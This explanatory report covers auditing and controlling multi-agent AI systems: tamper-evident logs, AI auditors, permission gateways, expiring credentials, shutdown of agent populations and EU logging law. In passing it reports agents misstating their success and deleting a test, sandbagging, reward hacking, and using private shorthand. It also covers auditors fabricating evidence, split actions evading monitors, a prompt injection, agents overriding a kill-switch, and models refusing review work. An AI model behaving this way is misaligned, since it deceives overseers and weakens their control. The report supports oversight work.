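### Signed agent traces in 2026

Many agents still keep logs that they can edit. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, as of March 2026 and found that it stored its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

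Ge proposes an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change them. It records each tool call with its inputs, result, time and the agent responsible. The same design isolates agents from the rest of the machine, limits their permissions and has a judge model check their actions. In a test of the whole system on 100 tool calls, the median delay was about 980 milliseconds, but everything except the judge took about 18, so logging added little delay. The system blocked 96% of the attacks, in which outsiders planted malicious text or plugins. None involved a company altering its own records. The results also don't show that the log would be safe from an intruder, because the prototype wrote to local files rather than the write-once storage Ge recommends for real use.

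*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses dealings between companies. Each agent would sign every action into a hash chain, using a key protected by the core of the operating system. A separate identity card would tie the agent to its developer, code, operator and place of use. The team's earlier design used a blockchain, a ledger that all participants share, but this brought delays, fees and the need for everyone to join. InterSAGE does not use one. Companies usually control the operating systems on their own machines, though, so a trading partner would still need some reason to trust the signer's computer. The proposal is also untested, as the paper leaves performance measurements and detailed proofs to later work.

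*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) focuses on message format. Its agents search for signals that predict share prices. Each message has sections for routing, for content, and for marking whether it belongs to the accepted history or to a trial run that the system may undo. In an experiment, free text with the same information was just as useful for predicting the agents' later messages, but the fixed format lets software check each message and replay the accepted history. Li and colleagues say that this makes the system auditable by design, but that they have not stress-tested the claim.

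### What a perfect log would still miss

A log covers only the messages that reach it. If two dishonest agents both omit an exchange, their logs will agree. In PeerReview, too, one computer can cover up another's fault unless the fault also shows in messages to a correct computer.

An agent can also falsify information before it reaches the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. A hash chain would have preserved the false version. It is safer if the log is written by software that the agent cannot reach.

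A hash chain reveals that an agent has deleted entries but cannot restore them. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show why the loss matters. A company that trains an agent can set a very large penalty for misconduct, so rare random audits are enough to deter it if the evidence survives and the agent cannot predict the audits. If the agent can erase the evidence, the company has to make misconduct less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. Stronger audits also lead agents that still misbehave to hide it better. Keeping a second copy of the log out of the agent's reach would help the evidence survive.

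#### Honest records of misleading statements

An authentic message may still be false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. The evidence of the deletion was in the log of its reasoning, so a log of messages alone would have contained the false claim without the evidence against it.

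Agents may also write in ways that people cannot follow. In September 2026, the AI company Emergence reported that agents had been using a private shorthand with one another. A signature can prove who sent such a message and that nobody altered it, but not what the message means. An investigator can ask the agent to translate, but would then need to check the translation.

### Can AI read the logs?

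There are also often far too many records for people to read. In the $400,000 AI review of the OpenAI transcripts, the AI readers often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that people at METR had already labelled. With each auditor set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told the agents to sandbag and then removed the instruction from the agents' reasoning, so real cases could be easier or harder to spot. The newer models Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts.

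False alarms matter more when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 sessions involve misconduct, as in Zhang's study, and that an auditor catches 80% of it. The auditor will flag 160 of the 200 bad sessions, along with 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only about a quarter of its 650 alarms will be correct, and it will miss 40 bad sessions.

The same auditor can estimate how common misconduct is, because its errors partly cancel out over many sessions:

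share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% and the overseer assumed 5%, the estimate would be 0.7%. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how often agents misbehave, but not yet suitable where an overseer has to catch nearly every case.

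Training can improve auditors, but it can also make them less reliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to question other models and find hidden behaviours. Auditors rewarded for alarming findings, or for finding a planted behaviour, learned to fabricate evidence or state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better. Keeping false accusations rare also required including models with no hidden behaviours.

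Outsiders know little about how well AI companies review their own agents' logs. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged themselves. GovAI points out that this means little if the employees noticed only the obvious cases.

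## Can a harmful action be stopped without a central veto?

An accurate log can show who placed a bad order, but by then the supplier may have shipped the laptops. Some component has to refuse the order before it goes through, but it doesn't have to be the dispatcher. The ordering system can refuse a purchase, the bank can refuse a payment, and the carrier's booking software can refuse a collection, because those are the systems where each action takes effect. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, argue for checks throughout an agent's work because by the time a filter checks the final output, the agent may already have read data or opened network connections.

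### One policy at many checkpoints

Suppose the company lets its agents deal with each other directly but writes one policy for all of them. The policy allows orders only to approved suppliers, limits the total cost of the laptops to $48,000, and requires a director to approve any purchase over $25,000. The company signs the policy and installs a copy in each of its ordering, payment and delivery-booking systems, which then act as gateways.

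When the purchasing agent submits its order for $47,600, the ordering system takes four steps:

1. It confirms which agent sent the order.
2. It compares the supplier, the goods and the price with the policy.
3. It holds the order until a director approves it, because the amount is over $25,000.
4. It places the order, or refuses it and returns the reason.

The quote and the counter-offer never reach the ordering system, so it handles one message instead of the whole negotiation. Sharma and Shah propose a version of this for large organisations, with local control systems that share policies, but they give no measurements of how well it works.

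One difficulty is keeping the copies of the policy up to date. If a company has 20 checkpoints and each has a 99% chance of holding the latest version, the chance that all of them do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In the other 18% of cases, an agent that one checkpoint has refused may succeed at another.

Spending limits are harder to enforce, because local checkpoints don't share a running total. If the company has two ordering systems, it could give each an allowance of $24,000. Total spending could then never exceed $48,000, even if the systems lost contact. But although the budget covers the single order for 40 laptops, neither system would accept it until the other transferred its allowance.

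Local checkpoints also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. The news site Forkast reports that Claude Code asked users for permission 84% less often once it ran in a sandbox, because it no longer needed to ask about actions the sandbox contained. With that reduction, a reviewer who had 18 seconds for each request would have almost two minutes.

A company can install checkpoints only in systems it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish between deployments where one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, a company buying from a supplier cannot impose its policy on the supplier's sales agent, but it can still block its own payment.

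### Credentials that narrow with each delegation

A checkpoint has to verify what each agent is allowed to do, which becomes harder when agents delegate work to one another. A credential is data that proves an agent's authority. For example, the manager could give the purchasing agent a credential to buy up to 40 laptops from approved suppliers, for at most $48,000, by 5 p.m. If that agent needs a helper to pay a deposit, it can use its own credential to create a narrower one that allows only a single $5,000 payment to one supplier by 2 p.m.

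Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers described in 2014, make it impossible for the helper to widen its authority again. Each new restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

sₖ = HMAC(sₖ₋₁, restrictionₖ)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key, which here is the previous signature. The purchasing agent passes on all the restrictions but only the newest signature. The helper can add another restriction in the same way. To remove one, it would need an earlier signature, which it cannot practically compute from a later one. The ordering system holds the original key, so it can repeat the calculation and check every restriction without contacting the manager or the purchasing agent.

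Sharma and Shah want every delegation to include its scope, its expiry time, rules for revoking it and a link to the delegation it came from. They point out that an ordinary trace can record every call an agent made without showing which delegation authorised it. Ge would give each agent only the permissions its current subtask needs, so the helper would have no permissions left once it had paid the deposit. If hidden instructions misled it before then, it could waste the $5,000 but could not spend the other $43,000.

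Narrowing each credential doesn't limit the sum. The purchasing agent could give ten helpers $10,000 each, and together they could spend $100,000. The company needs a second rule:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Each b is one helper's allowance, and B is the delegating agent's budget. The ordering system can enforce this by deducting every payment from a running total for the original $48,000 credential.

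### Permissions that expire

The company may need to withdraw a credential early, for example if someone hijacks the purchasing agent. It could send a revocation to every checkpoint, but one might not receive it. Short-lived permissions expire without such a message.

Suppose an issuing server gives the purchasing agent permissions that last five minutes each. Shortly before one expires, the agent requests another, and the server checks whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority. The ordering system only has to read the expiry time. If the finance department revokes the authority just after the server issues a permission, the agent can keep buying for almost five minutes. If revocations come at random times, the average delay is two and a half minutes.

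A shorter lifetime reduces the delay but means more renewals. With N agents and a lifetime of L seconds, the server handles N/L renewals a second.

| Lifetime of a permission | Longest use after revocation | Renewals a second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.28 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 33 |
| 1 second | 1 second | 1,000 |

These figures are averages. If all 1,000 agents start at the same moment, their renewal requests arrive together every five minutes, so engineers usually randomize the renewal times. A checkpoint whose clock is two seconds slow also accepts a permission for two seconds after it expires.

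In Anthropic's experiment with the flooded queue, agents wrote programs that sent up to 30 requests a second. At that rate, a program could send 9,000 requests before a five-minute permission expired. A permission should therefore also limit the number of actions or the amount of money. Expiry doesn't undo earlier actions either, so an order that the supplier accepted at 12:04 still stands when the permission expires at 12:05.

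The issuing server is a new central component. It doesn't assign work or read the agents' messages, but if it fails, every agent loses its permissions within five minutes.

### When a revocation can't get through

Suppose the finance department revokes the purchasing agent's authority at 12:01, just after the network link between head office and the ordering system has failed. At 12:02 the agent, which can still reach the ordering system, submits an order. The ordering system has received nothing from head office since noon, which is also what would have happened if nobody had revoked anything. No program can distinguish the two cases from inside the ordering system, so its designers have to choose in advance what it does:

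- It can keep accepting orders. Work continues, but the system may place an order that the finance department has forbidden.
- It can refuse all orders until the link returns. Every revocation then holds, but legitimate purchases stop as well.

This is an instance of the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later. It states that when a network splits, a distributed system cannot both answer every request and guarantee that every answer reflects the latest information.

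An expiring permission is a compromise. The ordering system accepts the agent's orders until 12:05 and then refuses them. If the link returns before 12:05, purchasing continues without interruption. Refusing orders as soon as the link goes down would be stricter, but if the link is down 0.1% of the time, it would block purchasing for about 43 minutes a month.

The company can choose differently for different actions. During a split, it could let agents read the inventory but block their orders over $25,000. Blocking an action isn't always safer, though. An agent that controls the cooling in a server room could do more damage by stopping than by following an outdated instruction for a few minutes.

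Extra servers make this choice less common. The company could keep its list of revocations on five servers, record each revocation on at least three, and require the issuing software to check at least three before renewing a permission. Any two groups of three servers overlap by at least one, so the software always finds the latest revocation. If each server works 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least three are available 99.999% of the time. The choice remains if a network split leaves the issuing software in contact with only two servers.

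### Approval by several reviewers

Rules and credentials don't help when an order is within its limits but still a bad idea. The company could send each large order to three reviewers, such as a director and two AI models, and have the ordering system wait for their signed answers.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad orders and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, the result depends on how many approvals the company requires:

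| Rule | Bad orders that pass | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The 0.8% is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, all three rules let 20% of bad orders through.

Partial overlap does nearly as much harm. Suppose that 10% of bad orders deceive all three reviewers, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest, so that each still misses 20% overall. The share that gets past all three is then

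0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or 10.1%, which is more than twelve times the 0.8% for independent reviewers. Even with ten reviewers, the share could not fall below 10%.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers gives some evidence that people are less likely to notice a dangerous command if an automated check misses it. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%).

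Copies of one model are likely to have even more in common. Will Anderson writes that many agents could go wrong at once if one passes a harmful idea to others, or if they all encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. He recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He writes that most companies already use a different model, but few use one from a different family.

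Different models can still fail together if they all lack the same information, for example if each sees only one of the two $23,800 orders. Will Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail when a harmful action is split up this way.

AI judges that block malicious tool calls can also block many harmless ones. In Ge's tests, the best judge that ran on local hardware, Qwen2.5-14B, caught 98% of the malicious calls that came from poisoned messages and documents, but also blocked about 10 to 20% of harmless calls. If only 1% of calls were attacks, fewer than a quarter of its blocks would be correct. Passing calls through two judges in sequence, Qwen3.5-9B and then GPT-4o-mini, cut the share of harmless calls blocked to between 1.9 and 6.7%, but caught only about 92% of attacks. The attackers in these tests did not know which judges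 they faced and did not adapt to them, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### A thousand agents behind one gateway

In November 2026 Anthropic published *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), which describes an experiment that combined free coordination with central control of access. In the experiment, 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

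Dozens of Anthropic's agents had already produced such a proof in September. They took 11 days and relied on a researcher's guidance and a platform that tracked which parts remained unproved. The November team had neither. It used about two billion tokens, a third as many as the September agents, and its proof was a seventh as long.

Anthropic gave the agents 47 results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. It told one agent, the lead, to divide the work among the other 999. All the agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The run had a dispatcher, but agents didn't need to send everything through it. In Anthropic's early attempts at the September proof, agents failed because they lost track of the state of the project. A shared record solves that problem with or without a lead.

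Access was far more centralised than coordination. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access, and its only connection to the outside was a gateway that carried requests to the database, the store of finished proofs and the Claude model. Inside each sandbox, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards.

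Like OpenAI's July incident, this case involved about a thousand agents and a shared server. But OpenAI's agents improvised their message board where nobody was watching for messages, while Anthropic's agents had an official place for their notes, so staff knew where to look. Anthropic could also have stopped all the agents by closing the gateway, which would have cut off their access to the model.

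However, the run took place in a closed setting, and Anthropic calls it a toy experiment. All 1,000 agents worked for one company on one goal, and none had to deal with a supplier, spend money or use a website. Success was also unusually easy to check, since the proof-checking software rejects any invalid step. The purchasing agent in the laptop order, by contrast, has to contact outsiders, and no program can confirm that it chose the right supplier.

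### Stopping a whole population

Agents that start other agents are harder to stop. Suppose a lead agent starts three helpers, each of them starts three more, and this continues for four levels. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 helpers. In a recursive shutdown, each agent passes the stop order to the agents it started.

If one of the first three helpers has crashed, the order never reaches the 39 agents below it. These are orphaned agents, which keep running although the agent that started them no longer exists. Even small failures add up. If each handover of the order has a 95% chance of success, the expected number of agents that receive it is

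3(0.95) + 9(0.95)² + 27(0.95)³ + 81(0.95)⁴ ≈ 100

so about 20 of the 120 continue. The sequence matters as well. An agent that passes on the order and then starts another helper has created one that will never receive it, so each agent must first lose the ability to start new ones.

Expiring permissions can cut off orphaned agents' access without a list of running agents. If the server renews a helper's permission only while its parent's is valid, revoking the lead's permission eventually cuts off all 120 helpers. No helper's permission should outlast its parent's, or the delays could add up over the four levels. A forgotten agent also loses access when nobody renews its permission. It may still be running, though, and could send messages through any channel that doesn't check permissions.

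Some researchers want to build the willingness to stop into the agents themselves. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also covers "corrigible progeny", the requirement that any agents a corrigible agent creates are corrigible too. The paper gives an agent separate goals in a strict order of priority, so that obedience always outweighs success at the task. It proves a limit on how often such an agent, or one that it creates, would break the safety rules, even if training instils the goals imperfectly. But it also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever resist correction, so a company would still need an external way to stop its agents.

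#### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built such a system for its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that use models for training, testing and data processing, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

The method works because an agent cannot continue without its model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a system in which a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring model can itself pause the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request.

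The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions in a cache instead of looking them up each time. The five-minute permission involves the same trade-off, but the cached permissions expire much sooner. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt a lot of legitimate research. By November it covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements.

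The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop a job. In July, five and a half hours passed before OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests. A faster switch would not have shortened that delay, but automatic triggers might have. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now also stops work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

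Cutting off a model's output doesn't end programs the agent has already started, such as the ones that flooded Anthropic's queue. Control Room also couldn't stop an agent that had copied itself to an outside computer or ran on someone else's model.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can be unwilling to wait for a person's approval even if each agent is willing to.

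They start from an earlier model with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would help or harm. Waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action. If the agent expects the action to be worth μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, it prefers to wait as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here β measures how often the person chooses badly. An agent waits if it is very uncertain, but not if it is confident or thinks the person's judgement is poor.

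In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each manage an advertising campaign under one marketing manager, who has a kill-switch. Each agent can launch its campaign by overriding the switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and their combined value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. When σ and β both equal 1, an agent whose counterpart has scrapped its campaign waits if it expects its own to be worth at most 0.5, so either agent would wait in that case.

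The table shows what each agent expects from every combination, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 overrides | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 overrides | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, Agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by overriding the switch. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from overriding, so it overrides as well. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone, although both would have expected more if both had waited. This happens because an agent that waits allows the manager to run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

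#### How far the result extends

The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Any number of agents that would each wait alone will then also wait as a group. But a small departure from this rule can bring the problem back. Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.40 from its own action, and acting alongside another agent adds a bonus of 0.15, as a bulk discount might. The total of 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the agent no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with many other ways of combining the values.

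The model assumes two agents and a single overseer, who knows the true value of every option but doesn't always choose the best one. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and don't change their beliefs. In the example, Agent 1's advantage from overriding is only 0.02. The result is a proof about idealised agents and doesn't show how often language models would behave this way.

Communication could help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' AI systems that detect the same cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if neither waits. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, so a credible promise to wait would be enough. A promise would not work in the advertising example, because Agent 1 prefers to override even when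 it is certain that Agent 2 will wait.

Both examples depend on the agents being able to act without approval. Suppose the marketing manager's company puts a gateway in front of the advertising platform, so that neither agent can override the switch. The agents' only options are then waiting and scrapping, and the table shows that each agent expects more from waiting, whatever the other does. The agents would still have a reason to look for a way around the gateway, so the company would have to prevent them from tampering with it.

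## Who keeps the record when agents belong to different organisations?

A company can put a gateway in front of its own payment system and keep a log that its agents cannot edit, but it cannot do either on a supplier's computers. In their August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. This gives three settings:

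- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and agree to its rules. They can write the rules together or accept those of a marketplace.
- In an open environment, agents meet without a common authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

The stock, budget and purchasing agents in the laptop order are under singular governance. If the buyer and the supplier trade through a marketplace with binding rules, their dealings are under federated governance. If the purchasing agent finds an unknown supplier on the internet, the agent is in an open environment.

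| | One organisation governs all | Several share agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attribute an action? | The organisation, if its logs link each agent to a responsible person | Each organisation for its own agents, and the whole group if it has shared identities and joined-up logs | Only organisations that use compatible identity standards, and only for agents those standards cover |
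| Who can authorise it? | The organisation | Each organisation for its own agent, within the shared rules | Each organisation for its own agent, but some agents may have no responsible owner |
| Who can see it? | The organisation, if its reviewers can keep up | Each organisation sees its own side, and a shared monitor can look for wider patterns | Each organisation sees its own side, and nobody sees the whole |
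| Who can intervene? | The organisation | Each organisation can stop its own agents, and the shared system can delay or block a deal | Each organisation can withdraw its own agents, but nobody can stop all the others |

A company may not notice when an agent it doesn't govern joins its system. This can happen if it builds a chatbot for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead. An attacker can also draw an agent out of a supervised environment. The security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent add a new chat connection and accept messages through it from the attacker's bot on Telegram. A marketplace that logged only its own channels would have no record of that conversation.

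Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their business. Dealings between companies were often automated on one side only. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate on Walmart's behalf with suppliers, whose negotiators are people. Companies therefore have little experience of their agents keeping joint records with another company's agents.

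### Making a joint record before the deal

Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show what such a record needs to contain. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company cannot reverse the deal alone, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

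Shared rules could require both agents to state the terms in a fixed format before either commits to them. For the laptop order, each would confirm the quantity, the total of $47,600, the keyboard type and the delivery date. The marketplace could then hold the deal for a clearance period, during which either company's staff could cancel it. The companies would then have a joint record while there is still time to correct a mistake.

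Even when both organisations record the same statement, they may disagree about what it means. The buyer may read "deadline: Friday" as the day the laptops arrive, and the supplier as the day they leave the warehouse. The agreement therefore has to define terms such as "deadline" as well as the message format. It should also specify who settles disputes and what evidence counts.

To help investigators reconstruct a deal, Reid and colleagues also propose shared identities for agents and a tamper-evident log in which each company signs the entries about its own agents.

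In an open environment, a payment network can supply part of this record. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise agents to buy things through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. The shop and the customer don't need a separate agreement about agents, although both depend on the card network's rules. The payment record would not show how the agents bargained.

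### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that buys laptops would not normally be in either group.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

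| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Build a system that can record relevant events throughout its lifetime | Use the logs to help monitor the system |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can override its output and stop it safely | Assign trained people who have the authority and support to oversee it |
| Log retention | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |

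Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the retention period. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately and suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The logging rule leaves providers considerable freedom over what they log. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets a minimum list of entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result.

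These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2028, an older system could therefore interact with a newer one, and the logging rules would apply only to the newer one.

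#### Two logs, but no joint record

Suppose a recruitment agency's agent negotiates a shortlist with an employer's agent, and both are high-risk systems. The agency's log records that it sent 15 candidates and later withdrew three, while the employer's log records only that it received 12. Both companies may have followed the Act, because its logging and retention rules don't require them to use the same identifier for the negotiation, compare their entries or show each other their logs. If a rejected candidate complains after seven months, one log may already have been deleted.

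The phrase "under their control" creates another difficulty when the employer rents its agent from a software company that stores the logs. The employer may then have few logs to keep. The software company has to keep them instead, but an investigator must first find out which company holds which part of the record.

A regulator could combine the two accounts afterwards. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly and to retain relevant data. It can enforce these orders with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. The Office could use these powers to obtain records, but not to recover messages that neither company saved.

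*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient even when people work with a single AI system, because they can miss failures in how people delegate work, exercise oversight or correct misunderstandings. The paper does not cover negotiations between companies, but these add the same kinds of handover.

Official guidance could still fill some of these gaps. The amended Act directs the Commission to prepare guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including logging and oversight, and on the duties of deployers. The amendments also list "Agentic AI" among the technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise, but this doesn't create a duty to log communication between agents.

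Singapore's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and Australia's cybersecurity agency later issued advice with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Reid and colleagues recommend both as guidance on governing single agents. Their report addresses joint records directly, but it makes no policy recommendations and is not binding.

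### A precedent from finance

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two firms negotiate directly and whose value depends on something such as an interest rate or the price of oil. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators couldn't fully tell who owed what to whom. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report these contracts to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can consult. A repository stores the reports but doesn't choose trading partners or approve deals.

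In the EU, both sides of a derivatives contract generally have to report it by the next working day, although a financial firm reports for both when it deals with a small non-financial company. Suppose Bank A agrees to pay Bank B a fixed 3% a year on €10 million for five years, in exchange for payments based on a market interest rate. Each bank reports the parties, the amount, the rates and the dates. Each firm has an identification code, and both reports carry the same transaction identifier.

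The repository looks for two reports with the same identifier and parties, then compares their contents. If Bank A reported 3% and Bank B reported 3.1%, the repository finds the difference even if neither bank complains. When the banks use different repositories, the repositories exchange data to make the comparison. The United States generally requires only one side to report, which is cheaper but leaves no second report to check against.

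Matching proved difficult in Europe. Some reports had no partner because the two firms had used different identifiers, and others described the same term differently. Small error rates add up quickly in such a system. If two reports have 100 fields, and the firms agree on each field 99% of the time, the chance that everything matches is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%, assuming that the errors are independent. Most of these mismatches would be clerical, but someone would have to examine them to find the few that matter.

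In April 2024 the EU introduced a common file format and clearer rules on which firm creates the identifier. It also increased the number of fields from 129 to 203, which gives regulators more information but creates more places where two reports can differ.

#### What agents could copy

The buyer and the supplier in the laptop order could report to a neutral repository in the same way, while their agents still bargained directly. Each company would list the parties, goods, price and time, with a reference to the authority behind the deal. If one recorded $1,190 a laptop and the other $1,250, both could learn of the difference the next day instead of when the invoice arrived.

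The comparison with derivatives reporting fails in several ways. A derivatives report describes a finished contract, but the harm in an agent negotiation may come from an earlier message, such as a leaked spending limit or a hidden instruction, which would not fit into a field for price or quantity. Banks also have stable legal identities and regulators who can fine them, while an unknown agent may have neither. Two colluding suppliers could also submit matching reports of an inflated price.

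Reports filed with a repository on the next working day can reveal risks that build up over months, but an agent can place thousands of orders before the report is filed. A repository therefore replaces only the dispatcher's record, and companies still need gateways or clearance periods to stop bad orders.

### Registries, clearing bodies and agent markets

A repository for agents would first need a way to identify who is responsible for each one. A registry could give each agent an identifier linked to a responsible person or company, and other agents could check that identifier before dealing with it. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. No equivalent service exists for agents. Xiong and colleagues consider it an open question how to validate, on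 a large scale, the cards that agents publish about themselves.

If agents aren't linked to a responsible owner, one participant can pretend to be many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. In a market, one supplier could register 50 agents and have 49 of them praise the 50th. A registry that showed their common owner would let buyers count those 49 reviews as one opinion.

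MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that many institutions would run jointly, with ratings for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. The quality of these ratings depends on the reports behind them. Reid and colleagues cite research in which language models that summarised an agent's reputation gave too much weight to praise. They conclude that a rating system would need to reward people or agents for reporting bad experiences, and would itself need audits.

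#### A clearing body

An industry clearing body could also take part in the transaction. It would receive both agents' statements of the terms, check that they match, hold the deal for the clearance period and then release it. For a purchase over $25,000, it could require proof that a director had approved it.

This body would be a gateway for agreed deals, not a dispatcher, because it wouldn't decide which supplier to contact or what to offer. It would still share some of a dispatcher's weaknesses. If it failed, no participant could complete a deal, and a long clearance period would remove much of the speed that agents offer. Participants could limit both problems by sending it only large or irreversible transactions.

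#### A supervised market

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed supervising a whole market of agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues consider how prices, quotas, reputations and limits on trading could shape what agents do. They also suggest "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards a shared social goal. *Distributional AGI Safety*, from an overlapping team, is about the risk that specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous ability that none has alone.

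One proposal is to map which agents influence which others and look for places where abilities concentrate. No single company could draw this map from its own log. The operator of a market could collect the data and pause trading if it found a problem, much as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.

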